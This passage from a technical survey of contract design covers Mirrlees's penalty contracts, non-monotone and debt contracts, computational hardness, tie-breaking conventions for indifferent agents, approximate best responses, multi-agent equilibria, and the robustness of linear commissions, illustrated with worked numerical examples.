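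Limited liability also weakens the principle. Suppose a middling result leads to a complaint half the time after careful work and 80 percent of the time after routine work. A complaint is evidence of routine work, but the risk-neutral agent already gets nothing for a middling result, so the principal cannot cut his pay. She also does not reward a middling result without a complaint, because its likelihood ratio is 5/6, well below the best outcome's 5/3. She therefore keeps the contract $(0,0,3)$ and ignores complaints.

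### Mirrlees's penalties

Holmström's condition can also have no solution at all, even in what looks like the most natural model. Let output be effort plus normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, and let high effort raise average output from 0 to 1. The ratio of the two densities at output $x$ is

$$\frac{f_L(x)}{f_H(x)} = e^{1/2 - x},$$

which grows without limit as output falls. For low enough output the right side of the condition is negative, whatever positive values $\lambda$ and $\mu$ take. The left side is always positive, so no contract satisfies the condition everywhere.

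Mirrlees showed what goes wrong. Let the principal pay a fixed wage unless output falls below some very low cutoff, and impose a harsh penalty if it does. Suppose high effort costs the agent 1 in satisfaction. The penalty then has to be large enough that the extra risk of incurring it outweighs this cost:

| Cutoff | Chance that a hard worker falls below it | Penalty needed, in satisfaction | His expected loss |
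|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 in 44 | 7.4 | 0.17 |
| −2 | 1 in 741 | 47 | 0.063 |
| −3 | 1 in 32,000 | 759 | 0.024 |
| −4 | 1 in 3.5 million | 31,900 | 0.009 |

As the cutoff falls, the penalty gets much harsher, but an agent who works hard becomes so unlikely to suffer it that his expected loss shrinks towards zero. The principal only has to raise the wage enough to make up for that loss. Her cost therefore gets as close as she likes to what she would pay if she could see his effort, but never reaches it, because with no penalty he has no reason to work. There is no optimal contract, since she can always improve on any contract by lowering the cutoff and making the penalty harsher.

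The argument needs an agent whose satisfaction can fall without limit. Holmström's 1979 paper avoids the problem by putting a floor and a ceiling on pay, as the two parties' wealth does in practice. The argument also relies on the normal distribution being right far out in its tail. If a clerical error makes one result in a thousand disastrously low, however hard the agent worked, his expected loss with the cutoff at −4 jumps from 0.009 to about 32. The scheme depends on whether such errors happen once in a thousand cases or once in ten million, which nobody could learn from ordinary experience.

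### When a better result earns less

Even where an optimal contract exists and a computer finds it at once, it can be hard to defend. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* gives an example with four actions and six outcomes, for a risk-neutral agent under limited liability:

| Reward | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
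| Action 2 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 |
| Action 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 2.2 |
| **Optimal payment** | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.93 | 2.04 | 0 | |

The agent earns 3.93 for a result worth 5, about half that for a slightly better one and nothing for the best. If he is about to deliver a result worth 5.2, he gains 3.93 by reducing it to 5. A salesperson on such a contract would hide or cancel orders.

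Action 3 creates the most welfare, so the principal wants the agent to choose it, but action 4 costs him only 0.2 more. A result of 5.2 comes only from action 4, and a result of 5.1 comes more often from action 4 than from action 3, so high payments for these results would draw him to action 4. High payments for 4.9 would draw him towards the less costly actions. The principal therefore puts most of the money on 5. MLRP holds in this example, so better outcomes point to costlier actions, but the payments don't always rise with the outcome because the principal also has to stop the agent from doing too much.

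The contract costs her 2.04 on average and leaves her 2.95. It is also fragile, because it makes the agent indifferent between all four actions. If each of the three costly actions costs him 1 percent more than she thinks, he chooses action 1, and her payoff drops by a third, to 1.98. She could guard against small mistakes by paying slightly more for the right outcomes, but she would have to work out which ones.

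Errors in the probabilities can do just as much damage. In *The Complexity of Contracts*, Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2020) find that a principal who doesn't know the probabilities, and can only observe samples of each action's results, can compute a near-optimal contract only under strong assumptions, for instance that no possible outcome is too rare. Even if the principal watched 100 careful jobs, there would be a 37 percent chance that she saw no letter of thanks, and in that case she wouldn't learn that the best contract pays for one.

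The six-outcome example is artificial. The four best results are worth nearly the same to the principal, so she loses almost nothing by treating them purely as evidence of what the agent did. But Holmström describes a more natural case. Output depends on effort and on whether times are good or bad, so it clusters around two levels. A fairly high result may then suggest that times were good and the agent slacked, while a lower one suggests that times were bad and he worked. The optimal contract pays more for the lower result, which Holmström calls empirically implausible.

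### Ruling out such contracts, and what it costs

One response is to allow only monotone contracts, in which a better result never pays less. Robert Innes's 1990 paper is the usual reference. The principal can still use the same method because the monotonicity conditions are also linear. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (2025) gives the program with these conditions included.

Restricting the principal to monotone contracts can cost the principal little. In the four-action example, the restriction makes action 3 too expensive to induce, and the best monotone contract pays 8.8 for a result of 5.2 and nothing for any other result. The agent takes action 4 and breaks even, and the principal keeps 2.89 instead of 2.95.

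That contract is hardly an improvement, because an agent with a result of 5.1 could add 0.1 of his own money and collect 8.8. Innes also required that the principal's share never fall as the result improves, which rules this out. He found that under limited liability and this condition, the best contract is a debt. The agent owes a fixed sum, hands over the whole result if it falls short of that sum, and otherwise keeps the rest. In the running example, $(0,0,3)$ already has this form, with a debt of 4.

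In the four-action example, the best contract that meets both conditions is a debt of 2.35. The agent takes action 3, whose results are all worth at least 4.9, so the principal always receives the full 2.35. This is a fifth less than her payoff under the unrestricted optimum, but the contract is easy to understand and no one gains by gaming it.

In the worst case, the principal loses much more. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* constructs problems with $n$ actions in which the optimal contract earns her $n-1$ times as much as the best monotone one. This bound doesn't measure her loss in ordinary cases, which is an empirical question. Linear contracts, which have their own section, are monotone for both parties and even simpler.

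### When the computation becomes hard

The method is fast when the numbers of actions and outcomes are modest, but slow when either is huge. *The Complexity of Contracts* considers an agent who sells many products, where the outcome is the set of products sold. With fifty products there are more than a quadrillion possible sets, and the program must include a payment for each.

Finding the optimal contract is then NP-hard even when the number of actions is small and fixed. But if the agent will accept an action that is very slightly worse for him than his best one, an efficient algorithm can find a contract for this case that earns the principal at least as much as the exact optimum would. Dütting and colleagues prove that with an unlimited number of actions, it is NP-hard even to guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimal payoff.

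The list of actions can also become very long if the agent may combine several tasks. With 20 tasks, he has over a million possible combinations. Feldman (2025), in *Combinatorial Contract Design*, reviews the case where the project either succeeds or fails, so the principal only has to choose the agent's share of the reward. As with single actions, her best share is always one at which he switches from one combination to another. The difficulty of finding it depends on how many such shares there are and how hard it is to work out his response at each.

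If each task adds a fixed amount to the chance of success, the agent takes up the tasks one at a time, so he switches at most as many times as there are tasks. If the tasks reinforce each other, he never drops one as his share rises, and the best share is again easy to find. The problem gets harder when tasks partly replace one another. In one of Feldman's examples with three tasks, the agent takes up task 1 at a share of 5 percent, swaps it for task 2 at 10 percent, adds task 1 back at 25 percent and does all three at 50 percent. If every switch either adds one task or swaps one for a costlier one, the number of switches grows at most with the square of the number of tasks, so the principal can still find the best share efficiently. But under diminishing returns in general, the agent may pass through every possible combination of tasks, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee the principal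 any fixed fraction of the best payoff unless P = NP.

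## What the agent does when two actions pay him equally

The contract $(0,0,3)$ leaves the agent with 0.5 whether he does the routine job or the careful one, so he has no reason to prefer either. The principal prefers the careful job because she keeps 3.5 from it and only 2.5 from the routine one.

Any optimal contract that pays the agent anything leaves him indifferent between at least two actions. If he strictly preferred the action the principal wants, she could cut all the payments by a small percentage without changing his choice, so the contract would not be the cheapest one. Babichenko and colleagues use this step in one of their proofs. The six-outcome contract in the last section left him indifferent between all four actions.

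The principal's payoff and the agent's add up to the welfare of the action, and tied actions give the agent the same payoff. If he picks the one with lower welfare, the principal therefore loses exactly the difference in welfare, which here is $4 - 3 = 1$.

### Three conventions

Under canonical tie-breaking, an indifferent agent picks the action that is best for the principal. The report has used this rule so far. For example, under a linear contract with a share of exactly 1/2, he works carefully and she keeps 3. At a share of exactly 1/4, he does the routine job instead of idling.

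Under adversarial tie-breaking, he picks the action that is worst for her. The principal's problem then has no solution in the running example. Under $(0,0,3)$ he does the routine job. If she pays $3 + \varepsilon$ for the best outcome, he strictly prefers careful work and she keeps

$$6 - \tfrac56\,(3+\varepsilon) = 3.5 - \tfrac56\,\varepsilon.$$

The principal's payoff rises as $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards 0, but drops to 2.5 at $\varepsilon = 0$. No other contract gets her to 3.5 either, because careful work now requires a gap of more than 3 between the two payments, and routine work is worth at most 3 to her. In practice, the smallest extra amount she can pay is the smallest coin, so she pays 3.01 and keeps about 3.49.

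The third convention makes a recommended action part of the contract. Dütting and colleagues write such a contract as a pair $\langle t, i \rangle$ and call it incentive compatible if action $i$ is a best response to the payments $t$. The agent follows the recommendation because he cannot gain by ignoring it. With a single agent, this convention gives the principal the same payoff as the canonical rule, since she recommends the tied action she likes best.

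The two conventions can still differ on which actions the agent can end up taking. In the earlier example with success probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1, a middle action that costs 1 is implementable only at a bonus of 2, where all three actions pay the agent equally. If success is worth 3 to the principal, her expected profits from the three actions are 0, 0.5 and 1, so under the canonical rule the agent takes the third. She could recommend the middle action and he would have no reason to refuse, but she would earn less.

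A recommendation also helps when the choice that favors the principal is hard to find. In *Designing Exploration Contracts* (2024), the agent pays to open boxes with random prizes and then selects one, and he may face many ties at once over which prizes to accept. Finding the combination of tie-breaking choices that favors the principal requires a separate algorithm, though an efficient one.

In a Stackelberg game, the first two conventions correspond to two kinds of equilibrium. In both, the leader makes her best commitment given how the follower breaks ties, which is in her favor in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium and against her in a weak one. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) explains that researchers prefer the strong version mainly because the weak one may not exist. The running example has a strong equilibrium but no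 weak one.

### Why the canonical rule is nearly harmless

The canonical rule seems to assume that the agent is generous, but it is really a shortcut. The principal can make him strictly prefer the action she wants by giving him a small share of her own profit. Replace each payment $t_j$ by

$$t'_j = (1-\varepsilon)\,t_j + \varepsilon\, r_j = t_j + \varepsilon\,(r_j - t_j).$$

The new payments are never negative, so they respect limited liability. Under the old contract, the agent's payoff from action $i$ is $u_i = T_i - c_i$ and the principal's is $v_i = R_i - T_i$. Under the new contract, he gets $u_i + \varepsilon v_i$ and she gets $(1-\varepsilon)v_i$. Among actions with the same $u_i$, he now strictly prefers the one with the highest $v_i$.

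He might also switch to an action that was not tied before, but this cannot hurt her. Let $i$ be the action she was counting on and $k$ the one he now takes. Since $i$ was a best response to the old contract and $k$ is one to the new contract,

$$u_i \geq u_k \quad\text{and}\quad u_k + \varepsilon v_k \geq u_i + \varepsilon v_i.$$

Adding these inequalities and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives $v_k \geq v_i$. The principal therefore gets at least $1-\varepsilon$ times her payoff under the canonical rule, no matter how the agent breaks ties, and she can make $\varepsilon$ as small as she likes.

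In the running example, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ turns $(0,0,3)$ into $(0, 0.01, 3.04)$. The agent gets 0.535 from careful work and 0.525 from routine work, and the principal keeps 3.465. She could create the same 0.01 difference for slightly less by paying 3.03 for the best outcome and nothing for the others, but with the general method she doesn't have to work out which payments to raise.

In the six-outcome example, an error of 1 percent in the costs reduced the principal's payoff to 1.98. If she moves every payment 3 percent of the way towards the reward, the agent takes action 3 despite the same error, and her payoff is 2.86.

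### Agents who are only nearly rational

Breaking exact ties is not enough if the agent may also take an action that is slightly worse for him. Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, list several reasons why he might: the principal may be wrong about him, he may be unable to find his best response, or he may misread the contract. They assume that, of all the actions that leave him less than $\delta$ short of his best payoff, he takes the one that is worst for the principal.

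The same change to the contract protects her here too. Scale the rewards so that they lie between 0 and 1, and let OPT be her payoff from the optimal contract under the canonical rule. Again, she counts on action $i$ and he takes action $k$, which may now be up to $\delta$ short of the best:

$$u_i \geq u_k \quad\text{and}\quad u_k + \varepsilon v_k \geq u_i + \varepsilon v_i - \delta.$$

It follows that $v_k \geq v_i - \delta/\varepsilon$. Since $v_i = \text{OPT} \leq 1$, her payoff is at least

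$$(1-\varepsilon)\left(\text{OPT} - \frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}\right) \geq \text{OPT} - \varepsilon - \frac{\delta}{\varepsilon} + \delta.$$

A larger share $\varepsilon$ costs her more but makes his mistakes less harmful to her. The best compromise is $\varepsilon = \sqrt\delta$, which gives the bound that Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove:

$$\text{OPT} - 2\sqrt\delta + \delta.$$

Because of the square root, a small error can cause a large loss. If $\delta$ is 0.01, the principal can lose up to 0.19. The most accurate language model in Malenfant's experiment was off by 0.013 on average, and the bound on the loss from an error of that size is more than 0.21.

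Bacchiocchi and colleagues construct problems in which the loss is almost this large. In a simplified version, the agent can choose any chance of success at no cost to himself, and success is worth 1. Under the canonical rule, the principal pays nothing, he succeeds for certain out of indifference, and she gets 1. Now suppose he may fall short of his best payoff by up to $\delta$. If she gives him a share $\alpha$, his chance of success can be as low as $1 - \delta/\alpha$, so she can count on only

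$$(1-\alpha)\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{\alpha}\right).$$

The principal does best to pay the agent a share $\alpha = \sqrt\delta$ of the reward, which guarantees her $1 - 2\sqrt\delta + \delta$. With $\delta = 0.01$, she gives him a tenth of the reward, he succeeds with probability at least 0.9, and she gets at least 0.81.

To guarantee herself a positive payoff, the principal must make idling at least $\delta$ worse for the agent than his best action, so that action must give him a payoff of at least $\delta$. The payoff she can guarantee is therefore at most the greatest available welfare minus $\delta$, or 0 if that is negative.

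In the running example, the loss is much smaller than the worst case. The table lists the principal's best contract for several values of $\delta$, in the example's original units.

| $\delta$ | Best contract | What he might do | Principal's guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0, 0, 3.3) | careful | 3.25 |
| 0.3 | (0, 0, 3.9) | careful | 2.75 |
| 0.4 | (0, 1.4, 1.4) | routine | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | (0, 0, 3.36) | careful or routine | 2.32 |

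For $\delta = 0.1$, the general bound guarantees her only 1.93. As $\delta$ grows, careful work becomes too expensive to secure and she settles for routine work. In the last row she pays enough to make careful work his best response, although she can be sure only of routine work. She does so because paying for the best outcome is the cheapest way to keep him from idling.

An optimal contract exists in every row, although none existed under adversarial tie-breaking. The definition counts an action as one the agent might take only if it leaves him less than $\delta$ short of his best payoff, so the principal can rule an action out with a gap of exactly $\delta$. To break an exact tie, she needs a gap above zero, and there is no smallest such gap.

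Bacchiocchi and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for finding such contracts. It fixes a pair of actions, the agent's best response and the near-best action that is worst for the principal. Every other action must then either leave the agent at least $\delta$ worse off than his best response or be no worse for the principal than the second action in the pair. With $n$ actions, these choices could combine in $2^n$ ways. But the agent's and principal's payoffs from an action add up to its welfare, which the contract can't change, so the first condition is easier to meet for actions with low welfare and the second for actions with high welfare. Only the welfare cutoff between them is unknown, so the algorithm solves $n+1$ linear programs for each pair.

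A principal can also benefit from the agent's tolerance. Dütting and colleagues consider contracts in which she recommends an action that leaves him up to $\delta$ worse off than his best one, and he takes it. If he will give up 0.1 in the running example, she can pay 2.7 for the best outcome, recommend careful work and keep 3.75. She keeps only 3.25 with the pessimistic agent in the table, whose tolerance works against her.

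If she isn't sure he will follow such a recommendation, she can again move the payments towards the rewards, and the same algebra shows that her loss is limited when he best-responds exactly. Bacchiocchi and colleagues trace this technique to *The Complexity of Contracts*. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) applies it to a principal who estimates a contract from samples. Because of sampling errors, the action she wants may be only nearly a best response, and the adjustment turns her estimate into a contract with a guaranteed payoff.

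Learning agents are another reason not to rely on the canonical rule. Guruganesh and colleagues avoid it because they want their results to hold for every learning algorithm, however it breaks ties.

### When the leader cannot pay

In most Stackelberg games, the leader can't give the follower a share of her profit. She can only adjust her own strategy, which sometimes breaks the tie. In the coin-toss game from the section on commitment, the leader gets 2.5 if the indifferent follower replies with Right but only 0.5 if he replies with Left. If she plays Down 51 percent of the time, he strictly prefers Right and she gets 2.49.

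This is possible because Right is inducible, meaning that some commitment, here Down, makes it the follower's only best response. If the leader mixes a little Down into any strategy where Right is tied for best, Right becomes the only best response.

But the leader cannot always make the follower strictly prefer the reply she wants. Suppose Left always gives him 0, while Right gives him 0 against Up and −1 against Down. She gets 1 from Up and Right and 0 from everything else. If she commits to Up, he is indifferent, and in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium he chooses Right and she gets 1. If she plays Down with any positive probability, he strictly prefers Left, so she cannot guarantee herself more than 0. If she could pay him, she could commit to Up and offer him a cent for choosing Right, which would make him strictly prefer it.

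Von Stengel and Zamir showed that such cases are exceptional. For all but a negligible set of payoff tables, the leader's best payoff when ties are broken in her favor equals the most she can approach when they are broken against her. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) describes their result that in the exceptional games, the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which runs from 0 to 1 in the example above.

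Exceptional games can still be common in practice. Guo and colleagues study security games, in which a defender assigns guards or patrols to targets at random and an attacker who knows the probabilities picks a target. Algorithms for these games usually produce ties, because protecting one target more than necessary wastes resources. If the defender can protect each target separately, she can break a tie by slightly reducing protection of the target she would rather have attacked. But an air marshal's flight schedule or a patrol route covers several targets, so she may be unable to change the protection of one alone.

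Their example has four targets and one patrol that must follow one of four schedules. In the strong equilibrium, the defender uses each of three schedules a third of the time, and her expected payoff is −1/3 if the attacker picks the second target. No small change to this mix makes him strictly prefer that target. The best she can induce with a small change is an attack on the first target, which gives her about −2/3. A quite different mix would get her arbitrarily close to −1/2. The optimistic assumption therefore overstates her payoff and leads her to the wrong strategy. Guo and colleagues propose that she choose the strategy with the best payoff she can induce, which is not much harder to compute.

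*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) considers followers who may accept up to $\delta$ less than their best payoff. The leader's loss depends on the inducibility gap, $\Delta$. This is the largest number such that, for each of the follower's actions, she has a commitment that makes that action better for him than every other by at least $\Delta$. If $\delta$ is smaller than $\Delta$ and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, she loses at most $\delta/\Delta$. She does this by putting weight $\delta/\Delta$ on the commitment that most favors the reply she wants and the rest on her original strategy. In the coin-toss game $\Delta$ is 1, so for $\delta = 0.1$ she plays Down 55 percent of the time. The follower then prefers Right by 0.1, and she gets 2.45.

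Once $\delta$ reaches $\Delta$, the leader's payoff in a general game can drop abruptly as $\delta$ increases. This can't happen with contracts, where the bound doesn't involve $\Delta$ and the optimal payoff changes continuously. Finding the leader's best strategy against a nearly rational follower is NP-hard, even approximately. The shortcut for contracts doesn't carry over, because in a general game the two players' payoffs from a reply do not add up to a fixed amount. In one example, the usual optimistic strategy and the strategy that assumes the worst possible reply each earn the leader at least 1/4 less than the best robust strategy.

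In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) call an equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response that would leave the leader worse off. They show that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the leader has a unique optimal commitment, which is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

The reason resembles the one for ties in contracts. As long as the follower's reply stays the same, the leader's payoff is linear in her probabilities, so she gains by shifting them until he is about to change his reply. The coin-toss game is an example, with a difference of 2 between the two replies. This does not contradict von Stengel and Zamir, because she can still get close to the optimal payoff by moving her probabilities slightly away from the tie. But if she moves them only a little, a follower who makes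 small mistakes can still greatly reduce her payoff.

### Several agents

With several agents, a rule for breaking each agent's ties may not be enough. Suppose two agents share a project that never succeeds if both idle, succeeds a quarter of the time if one works, and always succeeds if both work. Success is worth 1 to the principal, and working costs each agent 0.15.

In Dütting and colleagues' formula, the smallest share that makes an agent willing to work alongside the others is his cost divided by what his effort adds to the chance of success, here $0.15/0.75 = 0.2$. If both agents work, the principal keeps 0.6. But if one agent expects the other to idle, his own effort adds only 1/4 to the chance of success. That is worth 0.05 to him, less than his cost of 0.15, so he idles too. Both working and both idling are therefore Nash equilibria, since in each case neither agent gains by changing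 his action alone.

A slightly larger share doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. To remove it, the principal has to give one agent just over 0.6, so that he works whatever the other does, and give the other just over 0.2. She then keeps a little less than 0.2, so the assumption that the agents play her preferred equilibrium is worth 0.4 to her.

The agents may solve this problem themselves. At shares of 0.2, each earns 0.05 if both work and nothing if both idle, so if they can talk they will probably agree to work. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024) makes this argument for contracts that tie one agent's pay to another's results. It rules out any equilibrium when another is better for every agent. Even if the agents play the remaining equilibrium that is worst for the principal, such contracts can earn her more than contracts that pay each agent only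 for his own results.

Coordination between followers can also hurt a leader. In an example from *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026), the leader loses the total her two followers gain. Her first option has two equilibria, in which the followers get either 2 each or 3 each. Her second option also has two, in which they get either 1 each or 100 each. If she assumes the followers will play the equilibrium that is best for her, she chooses the second option and expects to lose 2. But both followers prefer 100, so they coordinate on that equilibrium and she loses 200. The first option would have limited her loss to 6.

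When agents' efforts have diminishing returns, the principal can protect herself against a bad equilibrium by paying more. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2024) proves that if she doubles the shares that make a team willing to work and adds a small amount, every equilibrium achieves at least half the expected reward from that team's work (the "doubling lemma"). The proof is short if each agent either works or idles.

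Let $f(S)$ be the chance of success if the team $S$ works, and let $f(i \mid S)$ be what agent $i$ adds to it. At the original shares, each member of the team is willing to work if the others do, so $\alpha_i f(i \mid S \setminus i) \geq c_i$. Now take any equilibrium at the doubled shares and call the agents who work in it $S'$. A team member who idles there must find that working doesn't pay, so $2\alpha_i f(i \mid S') \leq c_i$. Combining the two gives

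$$f(i \mid S') \leq \tfrac12\, f(i \mid S \setminus i).$$

We sum this inequality over all the team members who idle. With diminishing returns, the left side is at least $f(S) - f(S')$ and the right side is at most $f(S)/2$. Therefore $f(S') \geq f(S)/2$.

The two-agent project has increasing returns, so the lemma doesn't apply. At shares of 0.4, an agent who works alone gains only 0.1 from an effort that costs him 0.15, so both may still idle. For projects with diminishing returns, Feldman reports an efficient algorithm whose contracts, in every equilibrium, earn the principal a fixed fraction of the best possible payoff, even if each agent can combine several tasks.

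Even when agents don't affect one another's pay, the best way for one agent to break a tie for the principal can depend on what the others do. Suppose two salespeople are each indifferent between the north and the south, and the principal profits only if they cover different regions. Neither can break his tie in her favor without knowing what the other will do. *Multi-Agent Contract Design* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2023) studies this kind of problem, in which the principal pays each agent for his own result but her reward depends on all the results together. The paper proves that finding the best combination of tied actions is NP-hard and concludes that the agents can't reasonably be expected to find it. In its model, the principal recommends an action to each agent as part of the contract.

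### Payment caps and unknown actions

A payment cap can leave the principal no room to break a tie. If she may pay at most 3 in the running example, $(0,0,3)$ is the only contract that makes careful work a best response, and it leaves the agent indifferent. She can't break the tie by moving the payments towards the rewards, because that would raise the payment for the best outcome above 3. If he breaks ties against her, she has to settle for routine work and a payoff just below 3, compared with 3.5 under the canonical rule. With a cap of 3.01, she would lose less than a cent.

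A fixed bonus budget can prevent the principal from breaking a tie in her favor. In *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (2024), the agent makes a series of decisions and the principal divides a bonus budget among them. If the agent is indifferent between several plans, she can make him strictly prefer the one that is best for her by adding a tiny bonus to each decision in that plan. The total added can be as small as she likes, but she can't pay it if the original bonuses already use up the budget.

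The convention matters much less when the principal knows only some of the actions the agent can take and judges each contract by its worst case. Gabriel Carroll introduced this problem in 2015 and assumed that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favor. In *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, Peng and Tang (2024) let the principal choose the agent's share at random and compare favorable with unfavorable tie-breaking. The principal's best guaranteed payoff is the same under both, except in one degenerate case.

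In the degenerate case, the agent has a productive action that costs him nothing, so the best contract pays him nothing. He is then indifferent between producing and idling, and the principal relies on him to choose to produce. Suppose instead that she gives him a 1 percent share of the output, and that the costless action produces 1 on average. He will choose another action only if it leaves him at least as well off, so it must also produce at least 1 on average. She therefore keeps at least 0.99 on average, whatever other actions he has and however he breaks ties.

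## Linear contracts for a principal who knows little

Sales commissions, music royalties and franchise fees are all linear contracts, which give one party a fixed percentage of revenue. Such a contract is usually not the best one the principal could write.

In the running example, the principal need only consider the shares at which the agent switches to routine work (1/4) and to careful work (1/2). The first leaves her $3/4 \cdot 4 = 3$ and the second $1/2 \cdot 6 = 3$, compared with 3.5 under the optimal contract $(0,0,3)$. A share of 1/2 gives the contract $(0, 0.5, 3.5)$. Its payments for the two better outcomes differ by 3, as careful work requires, but she pays 0.5 more for each than under the optimal contract.

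A share also rewards the agent for results that the principal would have had anyway. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* gives an example in which a free action always yields 1 and a second action, which costs the agent 4/3, always yields 3. The principal could pay 4/3 for a result of 3 and keep 5/3. With a linear contract, the agent chooses the second action only if his share is at least 2/3. That leaves her at most 1, which she could get by paying nothing. The six-outcome example has the same problem. The agent takes the free action at any share below 0.67, so the best linear contract pays him nothing and she keeps 2.01 instead of 2.95.

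### The most a share can lose

*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* proves that with $n$ actions, the optimal contract earns the principal at most $n$ times as much as the best linear one. The proof follows the agent along the upper envelope as his share rises from 0 to 1. At each switching point, the old action and the new one are worth the same to him, so the whole increase in welfare goes to the principal. Her payoff just after the switch is therefore at least as large as that increase. At a share of 1, the agent receives the entire reward and picks the action with the greatest welfare. If he takes up $N$ actions along the way, action $i$ at share $\alpha_i$, adding up the increases gives

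$$W_N \leq \sum_{i=1}^{N} (1-\alpha_i)\,R_i \leq N \cdot \max_i\, (1-\alpha_i)\,R_i.$$

The principal cannot earn more than $W_N$, the greatest welfare, under any contract. The maximum on the right is her payoff from the best share. In the running example, welfare rises by 3 at the first switch and by 1 at the second, and she keeps 3 after each switch.

Two other bounds hold for any number of actions. If the highest expected reward is $H$ times the lowest, the loss factor is at most of order $\log H$, because actions whose expected rewards are within a factor of two of each other can share one term of the sum. Ten doublings cover a range from 1 to 1,000, so the factor is then at most 20. Similarly, if the highest cost is $C$ times the lowest, the factor is at most of order $\log C$. A linear contract can therefore do very badly only if there are many actions and both rewards and costs vary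 enormously. Having few outcomes does not limit the factor, which can be arbitrarily large with only three.

The bound of $n$ is tight. To show this, the paper picks a small $\varepsilon$ and gives action $i$ the reward and cost

$$R_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon^{\,i-1}}, \qquad c_i = R_i - i + \varepsilon\,(i-1).$$

Each action always leads to its own outcome. With four actions and $\varepsilon = 1/10$, the numbers are:

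| Action | Reward | Cost | Welfare | Share needed | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 996.3 | 3.7 | 0.999 | 1 |

Each step multiplies the reward by ten and divides the fraction the principal keeps by ten, so she earns 1 from every action. Dütting and colleagues call this the equal-revenue setting. The optimal contract pays 996.3 for a result of 1,000 and nothing for any other, which leaves her 3.7. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, her earnings under the optimal contract approach 4, or $n$ in general, while the best linear contract still earns her 1.

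Few businesses spend 99.6 percent of their revenue on one worker's effort. The example also relies on a weakness specific to shares, since a debt contract that gives the principal the first 3.7 and the agent anything above it would earn the principal the full 3.7. A principal may choose a commission because she does not know enough to write the optimal contract. This explains the choice better than a guarantee that she will lose no more than a factor of $n$, which is a weak reason to choose a commission.

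### Actions the principal does not know about

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, considers a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions but suspects that he has others she knows nothing about. She judges a contract by the lowest expected payoff it could give her, whatever those other actions might be.

Suppose the principal offers the agent half the reward in the running example. Careful work would give him 1 after his cost. If he prefers some unknown action, it must also give him at least 1, so his pay must average at least 1. She receives as much as he does, so she is guaranteed at least 1. At a share of 1/4, the known actions give him no gain after his cost, so she is guaranteed nothing. Both shares earned her 3 when she knew every action, but a share of 1/2 protects her much better when she doesn't.

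In general, a known action with expected reward $R$ and cost $c$ guarantees her

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,(\alpha R - c)$$

at a share of $\alpha$. This is largest at $\alpha = \sqrt{c/R}$, where it equals $(\sqrt R - \sqrt c)^2$. The routine job gives a guarantee of 1 and the careful job one of 1.07, so she should offer the share based on the careful job, about 58 percent. The worst case is then an action that costs the agent nothing and produces about 2.5 on average.

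The contract $(0,0,3)$ guarantees the principal less. The agent gets 0.5 from his known actions under this contract, so he would switch to a free action that yields the best outcome with probability slightly above 1/6 and nothing otherwise. The principal would then keep 4 with probability about 1/6, or about 0.67 on average.

Carroll proves that no contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one. The proof converts any contract, such as $(0,0,3)$, into a linear one whose guarantee is at least as good.

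1. Plot each outcome as a point, with the reward on the horizontal axis and the payment on the vertical. Here the points are $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(7,3)$. The expected reward and expected payment of any action are averages of these points, so they lie somewhere in the triangle.
2. The known actions give the agent at least some payoff $V$, here 0.5, so he only takes actions that pay at least $V$ on average. Of the points at that height or above, the worst for the principal is where height $V$ meets the left edge of the triangle.
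3. Extend that edge into a straight line and treat the line as a new contract. Here it pays 3/7 of the reward. The triangle lies on or below the line, so the new contract never pays less than the old one, and the agent's known actions still give him at least $V$.
4. Along the line, her expected payoff rises with his expected pay. An agent who earns at least $V$ therefore leaves her at least what she had at the worst point.
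5. If the line starts above zero, the contract is a flat fee plus a share. Dropping the fee saves her money and doesn't change his choice.

In the example, the share of 3/7 raises the principal's guarantee from 0.67 to 0.95, because the agent now gets 0.71 from routine work. The best share raises it to 1.07.

The argument depends on limited liability, since otherwise the principal would sell the agent the project. But it still holds under several changes to the model. Carroll shows that if the agent must expect a certain profit before he accepts, the principal does at least as well by raising his share as by adding a flat fee, because a higher share also brings his interests closer to hers. Letting him choose from a menu of contracts doesn't improve her guarantee.

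Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, showed that whenever the best fixed share is above zero, choosing randomly between linear contracts gives the principal a strictly better guarantee than that share does. Peng and Tang found the best way to randomize, which still uses only linear contracts and can beat the best fixed share by an arbitrarily large factor. In the running example, the principal draws the share from between 0 and about 0.7, which guarantees her 1.83 on average instead of 1.07. Randomizing helps because an unknown action that hurts her badly at one share hurts her less at others, and the agent's options don't change with the draw. This weakens Carroll's theorem as an explanation of ordinary commissions, because employers don't set them at random.

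### A principal who knows only averages

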